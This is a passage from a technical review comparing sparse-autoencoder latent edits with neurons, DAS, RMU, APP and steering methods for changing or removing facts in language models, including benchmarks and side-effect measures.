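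Copying everything from the source city would give the correct continent for 46% of the pairs, and the three weaker SAEs kept the continent less often than that. Some of their answers must therefore have matched neither city's continent, which leakage alone can't explain. Poor reconstruction may explain some of these errors, but not all of them. At layer 5, both Apollo SAEs preserved more than 80% of the country knowledge and still scored only 44, compared with 73 for neurons and 70 for the OpenAI SAE.

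One row of the table is hard to make sense of. The plain reconstruction from the e2e+ds SAE left 1% of the country knowledge at layer 1, yet edits through the same SAE gave the right new country 86% of the time. Chaudhary and Geiger don't explain the discrepancy, so relying on that row would be unwise.

### Results on larger models

SAEs have done better on newer models, but they still trail supervised methods. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs for *SAEBench* and compared them on eight measures, including RAVEL. On Gemma-2-2B, they used the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates. For each SAE, they trained masks on 7,000 examples and tested them on 3,000 others. Half of the training examples required the answer to change, and half required it to stay the same. DAS combined with a mask scored 0.87 on a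 scale from 0 to 1.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the same test on a public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents. The SAE scored 0.706, with a cause score of 0.676, which implies an isolation score of about 0.736. An SAE in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored 0.717 on the same layer, with a cause score of 0.698 and an isolation score of 0.736. The layer's activations had first been transformed so that every direction had equal variance. The 0.717 score had a standard deviation of 0.009 across training runs, so the two SAEs perform about equally well on this test.

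These results are better than the similar score of 73 from GPT-2 small because cause and isolation are balanced. Doing nothing gives high isolation and low cause, and copying everything gives the reverse. An SAE edit that changes the target about 70% of the time and keeps the other attributes about 74% of the time achieves some separation, but it still spoils about one control answer in four. The scores also don't measure how much the SAE contributed, which would require a comparison with a mask over plain neurons on the same model and questions.

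*MIB* compares SAEs with neurons on tasks that include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and the sentences about John and Mary. DAS did best, and SAE latents were no better than neurons. This suggests the ranking in GPT-2 small was not limited to countries and continents.

The type of SAE also matters. Karvonen and colleagues got their best RAVEL results, at the usual numbers of active latents, from Matryoshka SAEs. These have nested groups of latents, and training requires each smaller group to reconstruct the activation without the rest, so some latents stay general while others become specific. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than some competitors, so choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error could mean choosing one that leaks more.

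Chanin evaluated one SAE five times with different random seeds. The overall RAVEL score barely changed, so a difference of 0.004 between two single evaluations would be reliable. For the cause score alone, the difference would have to be 0.075. This is probably because some masks change more answers and others protect more, and these differences cancel out in the average. Chanin used artificial activations to check some other measures against known right answers, but he couldn't do this for RAVEL because it needs a real language model to edit.

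### Changing one name in a sentence

The sentences about John and Mary allow a similar test, because each combines several separate pieces of information: the name that completes the sentence, the repeated name, and the order in which the names appear. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tried to change one of the three at a time inside GPT-2 small. They first built a supervised dictionary, in which the vector for "Mary completes the sentence" is the average activation over all sentences where she does, minus the average over all sentences. To replace Mary with Anna, they computed

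x′ = x − u(Mary) + u(Anna)

They judged this by comparing the edit with a full patch, which takes the activation from a sentence that has Anna in Mary's place. The supervised edit produced the same next token as the full patch over 80% of the time in every case they tested, although it swapped only one vector for another.

They then made the same edits with two kinds of SAE, one trained on sentences of this type and one on ordinary web text. For each prompt, they searched for the latents to remove and add that would bring the result closest to the activation from the full patch. With the specialised SAEs, editing two to six latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that completes the sentence. With the general SAEs, it often took 32 or more latents to produce a clear effect, and by then the edit had often removed nearly everything in the reconstruction,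 which is hardly different from replacing the activation.

As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the specialised sentences with decoder directions fixed at their random starting values. The general SAEs did only about as well as these controls, which did much worse than the specialised SAEs whose decoder directions were trained.

This result is tentative because the researchers had not tuned their SAEs thoroughly, and some of the general ones reconstructed activations badly. The search also selected latents by distance rather than by their effect on the answer, so selecting by attribution might need fewer. But the test let each prompt have its own set of latents, regardless of how a human would interpret them, so the general SAEs can't have failed just because their latents didn't match the researchers' three categories.

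### Whether DAS is a fair comparison

A defender of SAEs could reply that DAS trains on the task it is scored on. DAS learns its directions from examples of the wanted answers, whereas an SAE learns from unlabeled general text and only the choice of latents depends on the task. On GPT-2 small, DAS learned a rotation of a 768-dimensional space, which has about 295,000 adjustable parameters, while the neuron mask had 768. Chaudhary and Geiger also split their data by pairs, so the same 40 cities appeared in training and testing. With so many parameters, DAS could have found directions that sort these 40 cities without finding the ones that represent countries in general. In SAEBench, the supervised method made ten passes through its training data and the SAE masks made only two.

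Huang and colleagues' test on unseen cities answers part of this objection. Multi-task DAS scored 73.4 there, far below the 94 to 96 on GPT-2 small, but the scores are hard to compare because the test also used a different model and more attributes. DAS still beat the multi-task neuron mask, which had the same kind of supervision, by more than 11 points. So DAS benefits from choosing its own directions as well as from seeing the answers.

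Chaudhary and Geiger present DAS as an upper bound rather than a competing method. Its high score shows that GPT-2 small has directions that separate country from continent for those 40 cities. An SAE whose latents covered the same directions could have matched it, so the SAEs' low scores don't mean the task was impossible. The reply also doesn't affect the comparison with neurons, which is more damaging for SAEs, because neurons and latents went through the same mask training. In practice, for the Rome edit, DAS needs many examples with known answers for each attribute, while one SAE can be used for any question if its latents are good enough.

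### Why one latent can affect several facts

Sparsity can push separate facts into one latent, which Karvonen and colleagues call feature absorption. In their example, an SAE with separate latents for India and Asia needs both to be active on every mention of India. It can activate just one if it instead learns a latent for India, whose direction includes the Asian part, and another for "Asia except India". Copying the India latent into a prompt about a French city would then change the continent as well as the country, and the latent that looks like "Asia" would be inactive on every example about India.

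The same could happen with a latent that is active only on the Eiffel Tower. If its decoder direction is the sum of the directions for Paris, iron and the nineteenth century, setting the latent to zero removes all three facts. The experimenter would do better to keep that latent and add Rome through another one, though the model's activations would then include directions for both cities.

Feature splitting is the reverse problem, in which one concept is divided among several narrower latents. An edit then has to change more latents, and each extra one may also carry other information. In Chaudhary and Geiger's best SAE, the mask for country edits at layer 1 copied about 70% of the active latents. That left little of the base city's representation, so it is unsurprising that the continent changed too. Makelov and colleagues saw an extreme form of splitting, in which an attribute with only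 two values took up many latents without a clear meaning.

They also found that a strong attribute can make an SAE learn fewer latents for a weaker one. At one attention head that uses both names, their SAEs learned clear latents for the name that completes the sentence but few for the repeated name, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When they shrank the longer vectors, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated name. If a model represents the tower's city more strongly than its material, an SAE might have a good latent for Paris and none for iron.

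The evidence that absorption and splitting cause the leakage in RAVEL is mixed. Matryoshka SAEs have less of both and leak less, which supports this explanation. But the training method in *C²R* (2026) also reduces both, and its SAEs scored only about as well on RAVEL as ordinary ones. Karvonen and colleagues were surprised to find that RAVEL scores were higher when more than 400 latents were active at once, well above the usual 20 to 200. They suggest that stricter sparsity forces several concepts into each latent. If so, the sparsity level that makes latents easiest for people to understand may not be the best one for editing.

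Another possible cause is information that the latents miss and the reconstruction error retains. Karvonen and colleagues tried RAVEL edits with and without that error. Adding it back reduced the share of target answers that changed, and often lowered the overall score by about 0.02, so they left it out. That drop is small compared with the gap of about 0.16 between the SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and the supervised method, which suggests that the error isn't the main obstacle there. It could matter much more with a less accurate autoencoder, and running the control questions with and without the error is an easy way to check.

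## Leakage into unrelated answers, and comparison with other edits

Questions about the Louvre or the chemical symbol for gold don't use the activation at "Tower", so the edit changes their answers only if it also acts on the activations from those questions. To test for this, the experimenter leaves the edit on while the model answers questions about other subjects and processes ordinary text.

### How an edit reaches other questions

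A latent chosen for one subject may also be active on others. A latent for Paris is probably active on the Louvre, so setting it to zero wherever it is active would remove Paris from the Louvre as well as from the landmark being edited. Leakage can also come from a hook that acts where it isn't needed, for example by adding the Rome direction at every token of every prompt. A very large edit can push activations so far outside their usual range that later layers stop working normally. Even the answer about gold, which has nothing to do with Paris or Rome, may then change.

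The experimenter can reduce the second kind of leakage by making the edit depend on the latent. Let z be the latent's value, d its decoder direction, v a clamp value and a a fixed strength. The two rules are then:

conditional clamp: x′ = x + (v − z)d where z is above zero, and x′ = x elsewhere

added vector: x′ = x + ad everywhere

The conditional clamp leaves most activations unchanged, which makes it look much more specific, but it still acts wherever the encoder gives a positive value of z, even if the text isn't about the intended subject. For example, if the encoder gives a positive value on text about the Louvre, the clamp changes the activations there too. A cleaner decoder direction wouldn't prevent this, because it affects only what the edit adds, not where the edit applies.

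A latent that is active on few tokens can still affect many questions. If a latent is active on 1% of tokens, chosen at random, a 100-token exam question has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one token where the clamp acts. With ten such latents, the chance is almost 100%. Real latents tend to be active in clusters, on text about particular topics, so the true figures should be lower for unrelated questions.

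A conditional clamp on the Rome latent also can't insert Rome by itself, because it acts only when that latent is active, and the latent is at zero on the Eiffel Tower prompt. The experimenter has to use another latent as the trigger, such as one that is active on the Eiffel Tower, and the edit is then only as specific as that trigger. Liu and colleagues' lasting edits use a whole set of latents as the trigger.

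### Clamping latents below zero

Research on unlearning has tested leakage into unrelated questions in detail. Unlearning aims to remove a model's knowledge of a subject without steering it towards a particular new answer. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried it on 1,273 four-option biology exam questions. They used two small Gemma chat models, one from the first generation and one from the second (Gemma-2-2B). The first-generation model answered 44% of the questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the 172 questions that the model got right in all 24 orders of the options.

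To select latents, they counted how often each one was active on text about the target subject and on Wikipedia text. They discarded latents active on more than a set share of the Wikipedia tokens, such as 1%, then selected the remaining latents that were most often active on the target text. Whenever a selected latent was active, they clamped it to a fixed negative value.

They measured side effects in two ways. One was accuracy on exam questions about US history, geography, computer science and human ageing, again using only questions that the model answered correctly in every order. The other was the loss that the edit added on 50,000 tokens of web text:

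loss = average of −log P(the token that actually comes next)

One latent at layer 9 of the first model was active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its highest value on the target text was 10.88. Farrell and colleagues clamped it to a range of values while the model answered a question whose correct option was A.

| Clamp value | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | A keeps a probability above 0.99 |
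| 0 to −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less probable and C more probable |
| −18 to −20 | C has a probability above 0.99 |
| Below −20 | The probabilities stay about the same, but the added loss grows by several orders of magnitude |

Setting the latent to zero had no visible effect, presumably because the rest of the activation still contained enough information for the answer. The clamp that worked was negative, with a magnitude almost twice the latent's highest normal value. Even so, it increased the loss very little, and accuracy on the unrelated exams didn't drop for clamps down to −30. Editing other latents active on the same prompt either left the answer unchanged or changed it with large side effects.

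This clamp made the model answer wrongly in 19 of the 24 orders. For other latents and questions, the number ranged from 2 to 24. Farrell and colleagues point out that such an edit might destroy the knowledge, so that the model guesses, or replace it with a different answer that the model gives consistently. They don't know which is easier, but only a replacement would be useful for the Rome edit.

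Farrell and colleagues clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B and compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method. RMU changes the weights of three layers, using one training term that disrupts activations on the target text and another that keeps them the same on Wikipedia text. They plotted side effects against the model's remaining accuracy on the target questions, so the two methods can be compared where they lowered that accuracy by about the same amount. The SAE edits did more damage to unrelated exam answers, while RMU added more loss on web text. Clamping 10 latents added less loss than clamping 20 or 50, but the number of latents made no clear difference to the exam answers.

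The two measures may disagree because added loss is averaged over all tokens. If a clamp acts on one token in 1,000 and raises the loss there by 5, the average rises by only 0.005. But an exam question contains many tokens, and a clamp at one of them might be enough to make the answer wrong. A small added loss is therefore weak evidence that unrelated answers are unchanged, so an experimenter also needs control questions.

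After RMU, the first model chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%. Some of the correct answers it lost may therefore reflect a bias toward one letter rather than missing knowledge.

Farrell and colleagues also tested how much of the effect came from the decoder directions. They used the selected latents only to choose the tokens to edit, then clamped randomly chosen latents at those tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, this removed much less of the target knowledge and added more loss, so the original directions mattered. On the first-generation model, the random directions worked just as well. It seems that the encoder served there as a classifier for the subject, and that any large change to the activations was enough to spoil the answer. Such an edit can be limited to relevant tokens, but it can't replace an answer with a specific alternative, such as Paris with Rome.

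### Turning latents down partially

Later work tried gentler edits. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, reduce each latent according to how strongly its current value indicates the concept to be removed. They call the method Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities, or APP. From labelled texts, they estimate how common each value of the latent is under each concept, then compute

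p = density under the target concept / sum of the densities under all concepts

new value = (1 − p) × old value

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a latent has a value of 50 on a news story, and the density of that value is 0.06 for sport and 0.04 for all other topics combined. Then p is 0.6 and the value drops to 20. On another story, where the latent has a value of 30 and p is 0.1, the value drops only to 27. Full masking would set both values to zero. APP also leaves a value unchanged if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target concept's average.

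Fereidouni and colleagues tested five methods on Gemma-2-2B with five datasets, whose labels included news topics, emotions and parts of speech. They scored each edit by how much accuracy fell on the removed concept, minus the average fall on the others, and calculated a similar score from the model's confidence. The five datasets, four SAEs and two scores gave 40 comparisons, and full masking came last in 36 of them. It also raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) more than any other method in every test, while APP raised it least. On news topics with one SAE, APP and full masking had almost the same accuracy score (0.601 and 0.602), but APP raised perplexity by 0.23 and full masking by 4.76.

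APP scored higher on SAE latents than on the model's own neurons in 38 of the 40 comparisons, but full masking scored higher on latents in only 19. So latents were more useful than neurons when the edit took account of their values, but no better when it switched them off. This is a better result for SAEs than Chaudhary and Geiger's, perhaps because news topics are easier to separate than a city's country and continent.

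Farrell and colleagues found that setting a latent to zero had too little effect, whereas Fereidouni and colleagues found that it had too much. The choice of latents could explain the difference. Farrell and colleagues zeroed one latent that is rarely active on other text. Fereidouni and colleagues selected latents with high activations on the concept, and different concepts often share such latents. For example, the four parts of speech shared about 18% of their most active latents in one SAE, compared with 38% of their most active neurons.

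Their score cannot distinguish an edit that does nothing from one that damages every concept equally, because both score zero. Full masking scored 0 on parts of speech with all four SAEs, but it also raised perplexity by at least 1.7, so equal damage is the more likely explanation.

Using APP on a single fact would raise another problem, because the formula treats all concepts as equally common. Suppose a latent's value is nine times as likely in prompts about the Eiffel Tower as in other text. The formula then gives a p of 0.9, so the edit removes 90% of the value. But if only one prompt in 1,000 is about the tower, the probability that the value came from such a prompt is about 0.9%. The edit would therefore strongly suppress the latent on many prompts about other subjects.

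### Latents that separate groups of facts

For an edit to leave unrelated facts alone, its latents should be inactive on them. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Knowledge Microscope*, using Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They chose facts from five relations, such as official languages and employers, and identified the latents that were active on them. They then gave the models sets of 2,591 facts, raising the share from these relations from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

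The latents were mostly inactive when none of the facts came from the chosen relations, and their average value rose as the share of facts from those relations grew. Neurons selected for the same relations had an average well above zero even with no related facts, and it changed little as the share grew. The latents' inactivity on unrelated facts is evidence that they are specific to the chosen relations. The rise in their average is weaker evidence, because any latent selected for being active on a group of facts will have a higher average when there are more of those facts.

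This specificity is to a relation, though, rather than to a single fact. Chen and colleagues avoided testing single facts because each fact activates so few latents that two facts could seem separate by chance. A latent for "the city where a landmark stands" would pass their test and still be active on both the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. The test also measures only when latents are active, so it doesn't directly show how editing them affects unrelated answers.

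In a separate test, the researchers set latents to zero and measured how far the right answer's probability fell. Removing only the most active latent after the feed-forward part of a layer cut that probability by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of removing a neuron. But they replaced the model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so some of the fall may come from reconstruction error. They also ranked latents by activation, and a very active latent could be one the model needs for many facts.

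Chen and colleagues also used latents for unlearning. Their method, FeatureEdit, erases private information. They report that it erased more of this information than neuron-based methods, worked better on reworded questions and did less damage to the model's general abilities. Like the results with APP, these results mainly support editing latents rather than neurons, and they don't counter the less favourable comparison with fine-tuning.

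### Why edits need equal effects on the target

A weak edit usually has small side effects, so comparing two methods at whatever strength each uses can be very misleading. Dividing the side effects by the effect on the target doesn't fully solve this, because for small edits the logit difference changes in proportion to the edit's strength, but the KL divergence between the original and edited outputs grows with the square of the strength. The next table shows one edit at three strengths, with invented numbers.

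| Strength | Change in the target's logit difference | KL divergence on an unrelated prompt | KL per unit of target change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.008 |

The edit looks four times as clean in the first row as in the last, although its direction is the same in both. A paper that compared an SAE edit at strength 0.5 with another method's edit at strength 2 could therefore report a fourfold advantage for the SAE even if both edits used the same direction.

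To compare methods more fairly, the experimenter first sets a target, such as a logit difference of −1 between Paris and Rome, then adjusts the strength of each method until it reaches that value, and only then compares their effects on the control questions. If a method can't reach the target without making the text incoherent, the experimenter should report that. The edits should also be similar in other respects. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, find that whether SAE edits look more efficient than dense steering, which adds a direction without using individual latents, depends heavily on how the experimenter matches the two, including which layers each one changes.

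In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) ran a matched comparison of two ways to edit single facts, using 30 CounterFact edits on GPT-2. For each edit, he computed one vector that followed the gradient of the log-odds between the two answers, and another that corrected this gradient to favour directions with little effect on the rest of the output. He scaled both vectors until they shifted the log-odds by 5, and used the same rule to decide which prompts they applied to. Both methods reached the target on all 30 edits, but the KL divergence over other tokens was about 10.6 times as large with the plain gradient (95% interval 8.5 to 13.4).

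Neither vector came from an SAE, so the result doesn't show whether latents would do better or worse. It does show that two methods can both succeed on every edit and still differ tenfold in their side effects. Picozzi's correction also sets a demanding standard for SAE edits, because it directly reduces unwanted changes in the output.

### Which unrelated behaviour to test

Even when two edits change the target answer equally, the comparison depends on what counts as a side effect. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three things that an edit should preserve: general abilities such as fluency and benchmark accuracy, behaviour closely related to the target, and that related behaviour under unusual or adversarial prompts. For the Rome edit, ordinary text and arithmetic would test general abilities, and "The Louvre is in the city of" would test related behaviour.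 Putting an irrelevant sentence about Rome before that prompt would test the robustness of the related behaviour.

Goyal and Daumé list 12 earlier steering papers and benchmarks. Eight tested fluency or general performance, two tested closely related behaviour (one only partly), and none tested related behaviour under unusual prompts.

Their experiments suggest that this omission matters, although they excluded SAE methods because earlier results were poor. In one experiment, they steered models to follow a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steered models stayed fluent, kept their benchmark scores and could still answer from memory when there was no text, but they became more likely to follow irrelevant or misleading texts. Similarly, an edited model that gives the right city for the Louvre on a plain prompt might give the wrong one when the prompt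 mentions Rome.

### AxBench and the dispute over its results

The best-known comparison between SAEs and other methods is AxBench (2025), which tests whether a method can get a given concept into a model's generated text. Jørgensen and Hansen describe its scoring. A language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

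score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 gives an overall score of 0. An edit therefore can't score well if it fills the response with the concept until the response no longer makes sense. Bhalla and colleagues also measured both coherence and intervention success, because a stronger edit can increase intervention success while reducing coherence.

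On AxBench, SAEs did worse than several simple methods, and all the methods that changed the model's internals did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that faulty labels were partly to blame. AxBench used latent descriptions written by a language model. If a latent represents baseball but is labeled "summer", turning it up will fail the test even though the latent works.

They therefore built new labels from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. They looked for latents active on most posts with a given tag and few without it, ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, and removed latents with very low output scores. This left up to 50 latent-label pairs per site, which they tested at two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

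On several sites, the SAE scores came close to AxBench's reported score for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the weights. Latents picked at random with their original labels scored about as badly as before. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement seems to come from better matches between latents and labels. Prompting still scored higher, although the gap in the concept rating mostly closed.

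The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the two methods were scored on different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, while their own scores are for Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags, probably because they are simpler, so LoRA might have too. They also tested only the concepts that best matched a latent. Someone who needs to edit a particular concept can't switch to another one that has a better latent.

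Jørgensen and Hansen accept that prompting is hard to beat, since developers train these models to follow instructions. They describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products. The Rome edit fits this view, since its purpose is usually to learn how the model represents the tower's city.

Neither study shows how well SAEs edit single facts. On AxBench, a method scores well if it gets a concept such as baseball into the response to any instruction, even an unrelated one. A method that made the model mention Rome in every answer could therefore score well, but it would fail the control questions used to test a factual edit.

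### Predicting side effects from a latent's statistics

Testing every candidate latent on hundreds of unrelated prompts takes a lot of computation, so two studies from 2026 try to predict side effects in advance. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, sampled 300 latents from an SAE for each of four models. For each latent, Duan added one unit of its decoder direction at the final token of various texts and counted how many latents in a later layer changed by more than 0.05. Duan then divided the average count by the average size of the logit change.

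Duan also measured stability, meaning how consistently the edit changed the logits in the same direction across texts. He predicted both quantities from statistics that require no edit, including how similar the latent's decoder direction is to its nearest neighbours, how often the latent is active together with others, and how much its direction changes the logits when applied directly to the unembedding.

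The predictions of how many latents would change were moderately good, with rank correlations with the measured values of 0.56 on GPT-2 small, 0.61 on Pythia-70M, 0.38 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 on Llama-3.1-8B. Similarity to neighbouring directions was the most useful statistic on GPT-2, while the direct effect on the logits was best for predicting the spread on Pythia and Llama. An experimenter with a new model or SAE would therefore have to measure side effects on a sample of latents before predicting the rest.

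Duan then used the predictions to choose latents he hadn't trained on, and tested them on new texts. The table gives the number of latents changed per unit of effect, which isn't comparable between models.

| Model | Predicted to be clean | Predicted to be messy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.49 | 4.01 | 13% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.68 | 0.71 | 4% (not statistically clear) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.433 | 0.450 | 4% |
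| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.209 | 0.281 | 26% |

These figures compare the two ends of the ranking, so the gain over an arbitrary latent is probably smaller. The latents predicted to be clean were also more stable on GPT-2 and Pythia, but not clearly so on the two larger models.

Duan's edits were also far smaller than Jørgensen and Hansen's clamps, which started at 100. When he doubled the strength on GPT-2, the advantage in the number of changed latents weakened. A change in later latents is only a proxy for leakage, since many latents could change slightly without affecting any answer, while a change in just one could make the model place the Louvre in Rome.

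### Predicting the total change in the output

Picozzi's method predicts the change in the model's output itself. If an edit adds a small vector δ to an activation, then

KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

The matrix G, a form of the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction of the activation. It is easiest to understand at the logits, where the formula becomes

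KL divergence ≈ ½ × variance of the logit changes

with each token weighted by its original probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero, as it should be. For an edit at an earlier layer, the calculation first uses the model's derivatives to estimate how δ will change the logits.

The next table compares the formula's prediction with the exact divergence for the two-latent edit in the running example (second row) and for an edit a tenth as large.

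| Change in Paris and Rome logits | Predicted KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 and +0.2 | 0.0026 | 0.0030 |
| −3 and +2 | 0.26 | 1.22 |

The prediction is close for the small edit and almost five times too low for the edit that changes the answer. The formula assumes the variance stays the same, but as Paris's lead shrinks, further changes to the logits have a larger effect on the probabilities.

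Picozzi tested the prediction on 57 SAE latents at one layer of Pythia-410M. In each of 303 ablations, he set one active latent to zero and measured the actual KL divergence. The predicted and measured values had a rank correlation of 0.997. Ranking the ablations by how active the latent was, which takes almost no computation, gave a correlation of 0.896.

A high rank correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes are right, since predictions that were all five times too low would still have a rank correlation of 1. In a separate test of small changes to the activations of 11 models, the predicted sizes were accurate too, with measured divergences between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted ones. But the ablation result comes from a single-author preprint and covers one SAE on one model. It also tests only removal, and an edit that inserts Rome may be larger than ablating one latent.

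The formula also predicts the total change, wanted and unwanted together. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, a perfect edit would have a high KL divergence because it would move most of the probability from Paris to Rome. Picozzi therefore also divides the squared predicted effect on a chosen set of tokens by the predicted KL divergence. In the same ablations, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the share of the probability change that fell on those tokens, compared with 0.506 for attribution. But attribution was better at predicting the size of the effect on those tokens. An experimenter could use attribution to find latents that favour Rome over Paris, then use the ratio to drop those that also cause too much unwanted change.

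Predicting leakage into unrelated answers requires calculating G on unrelated prompts. Picozzi did this for vectors without an SAE, averaging G over four reference prompts and using the average to design an edit that could be reused on new target prompts. In four models, when the two edits had the same effect on the prompts used to build them, the plain gradient changed the reference texts about three to six times as much as Picozzi's edit, measured by KL divergence. But those texts were continuations of the four reference prompts, so the test doesn't show whether Picozzi's edit would also leak less into prompts left out of the average.
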